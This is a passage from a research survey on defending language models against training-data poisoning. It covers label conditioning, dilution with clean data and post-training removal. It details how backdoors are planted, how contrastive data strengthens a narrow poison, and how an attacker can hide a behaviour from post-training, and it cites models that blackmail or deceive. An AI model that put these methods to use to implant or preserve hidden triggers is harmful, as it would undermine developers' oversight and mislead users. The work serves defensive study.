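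Running the model under the trusted label should help, because the model no longer has to guess. It is unclear how well this would carry over to an assistant, since Gao and colleagues did not study how conditioning interacts with post-training. If the developer left the label out of the example conversations, the model might learn to behave as an assistant without reference to it. If the developer included the label in every conversation, the label would have to stay in place whenever anyone used the model. The prompts that drew bad text from Korbak and colleagues' models also worked under the good marker, so the trusted label does not rule out behaviour learned elsewhere.

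### Poison that arrives when there are no labels

An attacker could also poison the final phase of MeCo's training, where a poisoned document needs no false label because the model learns from every document in the same way. Gao and colleagues left the labels off the last 16 billion of the 160 billion tokens because a model trained only on labelled documents did badly without a label, averaging 50.3% on their tests against 55.7% for an ordinary model.

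If the 1,000 planted documents in the earlier example were spread evenly through training, about 100 would fall in the final phase, five times the 20 that obtained the trusted label without imitation. Spreading the unlabelled documents throughout training, as Fan and colleagues did, would leave about the same number without a label. But it would avoid concentrating those documents at the end, where Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI behaviour had more effect.

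A developer could instead restrict the final, unlabelled phase to documents that the labeller would mark as trusted. This would filter only a tenth of the training data, so it would discard much less honest text than filtering all of it. It would exclude planted documents that the labeller marked as untrusted, but an article that received the trusted label by imitating curated text would still be eligible.

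## Dilution: whether more good documents weaken a chosen poison

Conditioning gives no protection against a poisoned document that obtains the trusted label. Dilution might, because it does not require telling poisoned documents from clean ones. How much good text a developer needs depends on whether a poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. If the share matters, doubling the clean data means an attacker must plant twice as many documents for the same effect, but if only the number matters, the extra clean data does not help.

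### Evidence that the number matters

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents can implant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of every size, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents paired a trigger, an unusual string of characters, with gibberish.

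The team then had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were too few to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share more than 20 times smaller, but the attack was just as effective.

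The same pattern held for a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that taught this switch, and varied the poison's share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to make the same switch, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

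In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If share had been decisive, the larger dataset would have needed about 1,700. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers mean little.

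Clean text had more effect when it came after the poison. When the team continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text alone, the attack's success rate fell slowly. In the Llama experiment, training on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero. A developer who adds good documents therefore has reason to add them late, as Tice and colleagues' timing results also suggest.

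### Evidence that share matters

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 on answers from a model instructed to favour Catholicism, after removing any answers that referred to Catholicism. They counted how often the trained model named Catholicism when asked for its favourites. Doubling both the poisoned examples, from 2,000 to 4,000, and the clean ones, from 3,000 to 6,000, left the poison equally effective. However, this comparison covers only a factor of two, while Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data by a factor of a hundred.

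The effect of some other poisons grows gradually with their share. When Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one company over another, the preference of their smallest base model shifted by 3.0 percentage points with poison at 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that when models were further pretrained on false versions of facts, the proportion of false answers rose steadily with the share of poisoned text, and passed 55% in models of every size when at least 90% of the text was poisoned. Neither result settles the dispute, because in a training set of fixed size a larger share also means more poisoned documents.

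The poisoned share of the training data also matters when the poison isn't designed to produce a particular behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. They did not test whether an attacker could produce a chosen behaviour.

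### Why the kind of poison may explain the difference

Ordinary text almost never contains a nonsense trigger, so a developer can add any amount of it without training the model to unlearn the backdoor. Nearly all the documents that contain the trigger will still be poisoned. But a poison that makes the model generally favour Catholicism could affect many different answers, and each clean answer on a related subject trains the model a little towards its old behaviour.

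If this explanation is right, the share that matters in both cases is the poison's share of the documents about the context the attacker chose. For a nonsense trigger, that share is close to 100% regardless of dataset size. This is an inference, because neither team varied the number of clean documents that contained the trigger.

The explanation does not fit every result. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier attack on the answer pairs used for preference training, which failed to implant a single trigger that worked for all harmful requests when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. The training method may therefore matter as well as the kind of poison.

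These experiments also used different kinds of clean data, which complicates their interpretation. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The clean data they increased a hundredfold was harmless instructions on other subjects. They did not test what would happen without the matching refusals, or with many more of them.

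### When good examples strengthen the poison

Those refusals are contrastive clean data, meaning good examples that match the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that adding such data can make a poison more effective. In some of their experiments, the poison did almost nothing without the clean data. The table gives the percentage of test answers that showed the poisoned behaviour. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last is for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

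| Behaviour | Poison alone, with trigger | Poison and matching clean data, with trigger | The same mixture, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 | at most 6.1 |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 | at most 0.3 |

The first experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. The team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all lists of numbers with no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists still answered in English. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model replied in German to 72% of ordinary questions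 that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

Longer training does not explain the change. The 5,000 poisoned lists alone still had no effect when the team trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were poisoned and reached 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is uncertain. A developer who checked a suspicious batch by training a test model on it alone would have found nothing wrong.

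In the second experiment, the poison was visible. The team trained models on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Earlier researchers had found that such answers can make a model write as though it lived in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, raised the rate of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. These rates are probably too high, because another model judged the answers leniently. The team reread 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century in related runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. However, the judge rarely counted answers to other users as 19th-century, so its leniency cannot explain the rise.

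The third experiment is the most relevant to a developer, because its trigger was an inoculation prompt, which is itself a defense. Each poisoned example paired this prompt with reward hacking on a small task, such as stuffing a definition with technical terms when the task rewarded them. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so clean examples replaced poisoned ones. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned, a fifth as many, the rate was 15.7%, more than twice as high. Under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt, the rate was 9.5%.

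The digit experiment shows that the effect does not depend on language. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. A network trained on these images without clean examples of the same digits read most digits from 0 to 4 as 7, even when they had no patch. It rarely misread 5, 6, 8 or 9 this way, since these had correct labels in training. After 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 were added, the network learned to associate the patch with the label 7. It stopped misreading digits without the patch and began to misread 5, 6, 8 and 9 when they had it.

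### Which clean data has this effect

The effect grew stronger as the clean examples got closer to the poisoned ones. In the reward-hacking experiment, the team kept the 194 poisoned examples and replaced the clean ones with common public datasets.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers to the same kind of task | 15.7 |
| General instructions | 9.7 |
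| Programming instructions | 8.8 |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 6.0 |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7 |

The contrast was sharper in the experiment with bird names. With 200 poisoned examples and 4,800 clean ones, the rate of 19th-century answers was 60.1% when the clean examples gave modern names for the same birds, and about 40% when they named other birds. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, the rate was at most 0.5%.

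Unrelated text weakened the effect but did not remove it as long as some matching examples remained. In one version of the number-list experiment, the model answered Michael in German 33.6% of the time. Replacing half the clean lists with general instructions reduced this rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the source of the answers to those instructions. Replacing all the clean lists reduced it to zero.

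The effect also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists but began to answer in German with about 500. Close to this minimum, dilution weakened the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 reduced the highest rate in any run from 16% to 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the behaviour persisted even among 400,000 clean lists.

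Clarke and colleagues link this minimum to batches, the groups of examples a model learns from in one step. The behaviour faded when a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This is unlikely to be a general limit, because the largest model Souly and colleagues trained learned the backdoor with about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch.

### A simple model of the effect

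Clarke and colleagues suggest that poison alone leaves the cause of the trait ambiguous. Every poisoned list contains both a task (continuing a series of numbers) and the name Michael, and the model could connect the trait with either. The model mostly connects the trait with the task, because the task is a larger feature of the prompt and learning that connection requires a smaller change to the model. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so adding them makes the name the more likely cause.

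They express this as a regression with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the fraction of the trait that the trained model shows in conversation when the trigger is present. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constant a describes how strongly the penalty resists connecting the trait with the task, and c describes how strongly it resists connecting the trait with the trigger. Both are measured in examples, so a = 50 means the resistance is as strong as 50 examples of the task without the trait. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c.

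To see where the formula comes from, let t be the part of the trait that the model connects with the task, and g the part that it connects with the trigger. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second grows when the model connects the trait with the task, which the clean examples contradict, and the third grows when it connects the trait with the trigger. At the minimum,

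n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g.

Writing t and 1 − t − g in terms of g gives

1 = g(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

and L is the value of g that solves this equation.

The team used a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3, and the formula gives the following results.

| Clean data | Last term, c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 examples, q = 1 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
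| 100,000 examples, q = 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 examples, q = 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Only the product of q and n_c matters, so a large amount of loosely related text can have nearly the same effect as a smaller amount of closely matching text. The effect also levels off as the developer adds matching data, and L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 in this example.

The team treats the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not account for everything they observed. It predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. In another experiment, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists led to a higher rate than 150,000 of each, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out batches, so it cannot reproduce the cases in which too much clean data weakened the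 poison.

### Broad poisons and narrow ones

Clean data did not always make a poison stronger. In an experiment with risky financial advice, the poison alone made Qwen3-8B misaligned. The clean examples were general instructions without a trigger. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, which was 4.8% before training. The tag in the last row was a made-up deployment code with no obvious connection to bad behaviour.

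| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | none | none | – | 19–25 |
| 1,500 | none | 30,000 | – | 3–6 |
| 1,500 | inoculation prompt | 30,000 | 49–54 | 3–5 |
| 6,000 | tag | 30,000 | 39–44 | at most 4 |

When the poison had no trigger, twenty times as much clean data returned the model to about its original rate of misaligned answers. When the inoculation prompt served as a trigger, the same amount of clean data did the same for ordinary prompts, but about half the answers were still misaligned when the trigger was present. There were only two to four runs of each kind, but this is the most direct comparison available between a broad poison and a narrow one. It suggests that dilution can work well against a broad poison and have almost no effect on a narrow one.

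Alignment documents lowered a base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and this is one of the broad cases. Web text about AI has no trigger and concerns AI systems in general, so a large body of text about well-behaved systems directly contradicts it. An attacker who expects dilution would instead describe bad behaviour in one narrow context.

Good documents about AI might then supply the contrast that the poison needs. They share the subject and genres of the attacker's articles but lack the attacker's chosen context and the bad behaviour. Suppose the planted articles describe assistants that hide the worst figures of failing companies. A model might learn that AI assistants are somewhat dishonest. If it is also trained on a million documents about honest assistants in other situations, it might instead learn that assistants are dishonest only about failing companies. The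 safe recipes that never contained fish may have had a similar effect.

That is an inference from fine-tuning experiments, not tests of pretraining. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, nearly always by training an adapter rather than all the weights. When they did train all the weights, the models learned the behaviour but lost it again in six of nine runs. They also found that unrelated clean data weakened the effect. One result carries over to pretraining more easily. A single pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists produced German answers 84% of the time, so the effect does not depend on repeating the same examples.

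A developer's good documents may also add little contrast beyond what ordinary pretraining text already provides. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged more than 9% of that text, much of it about AI, and hardly any of the flagged text would share the attacker's context. If the regression is roughly right, this text already supplies most of the contrast that a narrow poison can use. Adding alignment documents would then do little harm, but also little to protect the model in that context.

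Descriptive poison also differs from the poisons in these experiments because it can state its condition outright. An article can say that assistants hide bad figures when a company is failing, whereas a list of numbers doesn't show whether the task or the name matters. A model that understands the article can learn the condition without contrasting examples. Good documents might therefore not strengthen such a poison, which might be effective without them, but no experiment has tested this.

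Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that identify the source of an example, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested the proposal. It would not help if the trigger were the subject of the document, and it conflicts with conditioning, which adds an identifying label on purpose.

The more promising response is to add documents that contain both the task and the attacker's trigger but show good behaviour. The regression can be extended to cover these documents, although Clarke and colleagues did not do this. In the extended version, the poison's share of the documents within that narrow context matters again. With 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 contrastive ones, L is 0.76. Adding 5,000 of the new documents lowers it to 0.43, and adding 45,000 lowers it to 0.10.

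The developer does not know which context the attacker has chosen, but can try to cover many. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion synthetic tokens, or roughly 1.4 million documents. Spread over 10,000 subjects, that is 140 documents on each, fewer than an attacker who had placed 250 on one of them. Ten times the budget would give the developer far more documents than the attacker on every subject, though so much synthetic text might reduce the model's general ability. The developer's list of subjects would not include a nonsense trigger. An attacker who knew the list could also combine two of its subjects, and the developer would have about 50 million pairs to cover.

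## Post-training: which contexts it leaves unchanged

If a developer cannot write good documents for every context an attacker might choose, post-training might still remove what the model learned from the poison. Post-training comes last, and late training tends to have more effect. But it uses a limited set of prompts, so its value against a deliberate poison depends on how far its effects spread beyond those prompts.

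### Evidence that later training works

In March 2026 OpenAI tested the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Its researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of alignment documents, a second on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems.

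On the two-choice questions from the original experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents scored about the same. The model trained on alignment documents did better in a scenario with an incentive to blackmail someone, while the one trained on misalignment documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

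Reinforcement learning influenced the results of these chat and agentic tests more than the documents did. The models behaved better as this training continued on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, although none of the training dealt with safety. This is reassuring for developers worried about the general tone of web text about AI.

This result is less reassuring about a deliberate poison. An attacker would describe one kind of misbehaviour in one situation, rather than the wide range these documents covered. The difference between the models lasted best on the questions closest to the documents, which is the only place an attacker needs the effect to last. The models may have shown no difference in agentic tests because reasoning training removed the effect of the documents, or because documents about an AI's choices never had much effect on how the model used software. OpenAI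 adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment did not test the part of post-training that developers rely on to correct bad behaviour. Safety training might have closed the remaining gap or interacted with the documents in some other way.

On the chat tests, the model trained on documents about AI misbehaviour and the model trained on documents about good behaviour both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. The reason is not settled. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment failures more salient, so the model learned good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. It also says such documents might make a model better at detecting when it is being tested, in which case the scores would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

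Souly and colleagues tested later training against a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 answer in German after a trigger. One copy of the model had learned the backdoor from 90 poisoned examples and another from 180. Treating German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, they fine-tuned both copies on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. They also poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model during resumed pretraining, and 2,000 examples reduced its rate almost to zero. Training that model on 52,000 ordinary instructions first made little difference.

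These datasets were small, but they targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. The developer would have needed to know that the model might wrongly answer in German, though apparently not what triggered it. A developer who does not suspect that a model hides failing companies' worst figures has no particular reason to write examples that correct this. Souly and colleagues also point out that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 probably occupied relatively few weights, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service likely trains only a small part of the model. They say they did not test realistic safety training.

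Further pretraining on untargeted clean text was much less effective against the same backdoor. Immediately after poisoning, the 6.9-billion-parameter model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. The clean text quickly corrected those mistakes, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester trying approximate triggers would therefore have been less likely to find the backdoor after the clean training than before it.

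### Poison that survived post-training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that later training can fail to remove a backdoor. According to Souly and colleagues, the team fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two backdoor behaviours, and both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that a backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train against them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) says this may have taught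 the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

Supervised training on good examples worked best of the remedies in that experiment, especially on smaller models. The researchers introduced the poison after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) question whether a real attacker would have access at that stage, and they put the poison in the pretraining data instead.

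Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave each model supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe conversations, followed by preference training. The table gives results for the four behaviours they tried to plant.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish when the trigger was present |
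| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more text than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Models of every size shifted towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack also survived when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones.

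The one attack that failed had already failed before post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never reliably learned to comply with harmful requests, because they could not yet hold a coherent conversation on such subjects. The trigger still changed their answers, often into nonsense. Souly and colleagues cite this failure as consistent with their own success in removing a backdoor, but their model had learned the behaviour they removed.

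The bias towards a product or a false fact is the closest of the four to descriptive poison. It needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. It probably survived because the conversations used in post-training seldom compared the products or facts the attacker had chosen, so they did little to change the model's answers.

However, Zhang and colleagues' poison had an advantage that descriptive poison lacks. They wrote it as conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of several existing models, to make it last through post-training. When Graf and colleagues planted similar claims without question-and-answer markers, their largest model showed no effect after training on example conversations. A news article about how assistants behave also lacks these markers. But Graf and colleagues' claims were about companies, while descriptive poison is about the assistant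 itself. A model might apply descriptive poison more readily once post-training has taught it to act as an assistant, though no experiment described here has tested this.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data meant 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than a few hundred articles contain. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could reach this share through Wikipedia, based on an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of its English text just before a snapshot. They trained their models on only about 5% of the data that a full training run would use.

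### Whether suppressed behaviour comes back

Even if post-training suppresses a behaviour, later fine-tuning by the developer or a customer may restore it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They then derive how much further fine-tuning changes the model's fit to each dataset it learned from earlier. Under their assumptions, the change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

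(change in fit to alignment data) / (change in fit to pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of alignment data).

Ji and colleagues compare a model trained on two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, further fine-tuning changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 125 times as much pretraining text as example conversations, so further fine-tuning would change the fit to the conversations about 125 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. This number is an illustration, because the theory gives only a rate of growth.

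Two experiments by Ji and colleagues support the general idea. In the first, they saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained each copy on another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse, for all three base models and all three datasets. In the second, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, followed by up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster at first, before the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

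Part of that pattern might arise because a better-behaved model has more good behaviour to lose. The fine-tuning also trained the models directly against the good behaviour, whereas harmless fine-tuning hardly changed the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

Elasticity also helps an attacker less than it might seem to. In the theory, a model holds on to what it learned from its largest datasets, and a few hundred poisoned articles are a much smaller dataset than the alignment data. If the poison counted as a separate dataset, further training would weaken its effect first. Elasticity would help the attacker only if the poison reinforced something that much of the pretraining text already implied, such as the idea that powerful AI systems deceive people. This is an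 inference, since Ji and colleagues did not study poisoned data.

### How a behaviour can escape later training

Elasticity concerns behaviour that post-training has already changed. A different gap arises when post-training never changes the behaviour at all. Suppose the developer trains a model to give the answer y′ to the prompt x′. A small training step changes the log-probability of some other answer y to some other prompt x by approximately

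Δ log p(y | x) ≈ η ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′),

where η is the learning rate. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the log-probability that follows it. When the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, the product of the gradients is large and the training carries over from one prompt to the other. When they depend on mostly different weights, the product is close to zero and the second answer hardly changes.

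Training a model to summarise the accounts of healthy companies honestly should therefore carry over to most other summaries. But if the model has learned to treat failing companies as an exception, part of its behaviour depends on weights that matter mainly when a company is failing, and examples about healthy companies would do little to change them. The same reasoning can explain why Souly and colleagues needed so few examples. Their German questions and the backdoor both involved the choice to answer in German.

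Reinforcement learning has an additional limitation, because it rewards or penalises only answers that the model gives during training. If the developer samples N answers, a fraction s of the prompts fall in the attacker's chosen context, and the model misbehaves there with probability r, the expected number of bad answers is

N × s × r.

In a hypothetical post-training run with a million sampled answers, where one prompt in 100,000 is about a failing company and the model misbehaves on half of those prompts, there would be only about five bad answers. Training would therefore have little chance to correct such a narrow behaviour. The grader would also have to detect that a summary left something out. If it did not compare the summary with the accounts, the shorter and more cheerful version might score higher, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen the poison.

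An adaptive attacker would therefore use published recipes and the behaviour of finished models to choose a context far from the developer's post-training prompts.

### Contexts that training may cover thinly

The best-supported example is agentic work, where Claude 4's mostly chat-based alignment training did not prevent blackmail. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Plaut, who found that safety training in agents survived further training for helpfulness, but that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agentic tasks and chat. This difference is only indirect evidence that chat-based training leaves a gap in agentic work. The survival of safety training favours defenders, because it suggests that good behaviour can also last through later training.

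Agentic tasks also give an attacker more kinds of context to use, since the trigger may appear in what the model reads while working as well as in the user's request. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, for example, an agent could learn to delete a file or transfer money when it encountered a particular place name or network address, and behaved normally otherwise.

Format can matter even in a single reply. Dubiński and colleagues could still get a few misaligned answers by using a coding prompt after ordinary chat training.

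Some training data covers safety but not the relevant subject, as with the safety examples of Tice and colleagues. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct measurement in *Thought-Transfer*, using poison introduced during fine-tuning. They altered 1% of a set of worked solutions so that a model would behave as the attacker wanted on a task that was not in the training data. The table shows how often the model did so before and after further training.

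| Model | Further training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Clean reasoning examples | 81 | 80 |
| 3 billion parameters | Preference training, one pass | 60 | 56 |
| 3 billion parameters | Preference training, two passes | 60 | 51 |

The preference training used mathematics problems, which had little in common with the attacker's task. The second pass also lowered the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 64% to 51%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the attack's decline. There were as many clean examples as examples in the entire poisoned dataset, so a developer judging by number would have expected them to have a larger effect.

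This poison worked through demonstrations of reasoning, and its creators had access to fine-tuning data that an outsider planting articles would not have. Its persistence shows that further training on something else can leave a behaviour almost intact, but not that a description of the behaviour in pretraining data would be equally durable.

### Broader training

These gaps may come from narrow post-training, in which case a developer who covers more kinds of task would leave an attacker fewer places to hide a behaviour. Anthropic's success in ending the blackmail gives this some support, but Anthropic already knew about that problem. For poisoning, it matters more whether training in some contexts removes bad behaviour from contexts that the developer has not identified.

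Huang and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence on this. They planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent and tested a defender who did not know its trigger. The defender planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the agent to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original trigger kept working, worked less often, or began to set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. The second step removed almost all the remaining backdoors. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the agent learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

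Planting two to four backdoors together helped the attacker against the first step, which erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21. After the first step, no original backdoor survived intact if the defender's trigger was of the same type, such as another place name or another language. Some did survive intact when the types differed, which suggests that a defender should practise on a variety of triggers.

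The design of the backdoors may have made them easier to remove. In all of them, the model announced that it had recognised the trigger before it carried out the harmful action, which gave the defender's training a shared step to target. A real attacker would have no reason to include this announcement. The attackers also created the backdoors by fine-tuning on demonstrations and did not try to make them last. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the agent's intermediate layers even after successful removal, when the agent behaved normally.

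*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes an attack on programming agents that is designed to survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The attacker starts with a model that already has a backdoor and modifies its weights. Someone who can only plant documents cannot do this, so the result is more relevant to a developer who builds on a model from an untrusted source.

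Broader training can also have unwanted effects beyond the training prompts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that, in tests on gender equality, privacy and physical safety, models trained on good examples sometimes carried the behaviour into contexts where it was inappropriate.

Another proposed remedy is to train a model on its own answers (on-policy training), which lets the developer correct what the model does. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on their own answers sometimes developed weaker hidden triggers, but those answers were harmful, so the experiment did not test whether on-policy training can remove a poison. The reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents* also graded the model's own answers, and the backdoor for insecure code remained afterwards. On-policy training helps only if some of the prompts bring out the bad behaviour.

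A developer could choose better prompts by taking them from real use. OpenAI already does something similar for testing. It searched anonymised ChatGPT conversations for situations that reliably led models to deceive the user, then tested new models on those conversations. Training on prompts from real use would make it harder to hide a behaviour in a context that many people encounter. It would help less with a poison aimed at a small group, such as analysts who review failing companies, because a sample of ordinary use would include few of their conversations.

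## How to test these defenses against an attacker who knows them

No experiment described so far has tested conditioning, dilution or post-training override against an attacker who fully knew the defense and could revise a descriptive poison to defeat it. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods. It would require an attacking team, a defending team, and four basic kinds of model: clean and poisoned, each trained with and without the defense.

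### Terms to agree in advance

The teams should first write down what the attacker knows, how many poisoned documents they can get into the training data, and what feedback they get. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers assume the attacker knows the developer's training procedure and can run trials against it. This assumption is reasonable for an insider but overstates the knowledge and access of someone who only posts on the web.

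The teams could also begin with a weak attacker. Forethought suggests increasing the attacking team's access until it succeeds, for example by letting it insert large amounts of poison at any stage, revise its attack against the frozen defense, or inspect the model partway through training. Once the attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing their method while the defenders revise theirs. Forethought designed this procedure mainly for methods that detect poison, but it would also suit methods that tolerate it. The teams would learn the least access the attack needs, which a developer mainly worried about outsiders could use more easily than a report that only says the defense was broken.

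The teams also need to agree on what counts as success. With the poison about failing companies' accounts, a clean model might leave out the worst figures 5% of the time by accident, and an undefended poisoned model 60% of the time. If the defended models stayed near 5% after several revisions of the poison, that would be strong evidence that the defense works against an attacker with that much access. If they reached 40%, the defense would have failed in the context the attacker chose, even if the average rate over all prompts had hardly changed.

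### Measuring the poison without the defense

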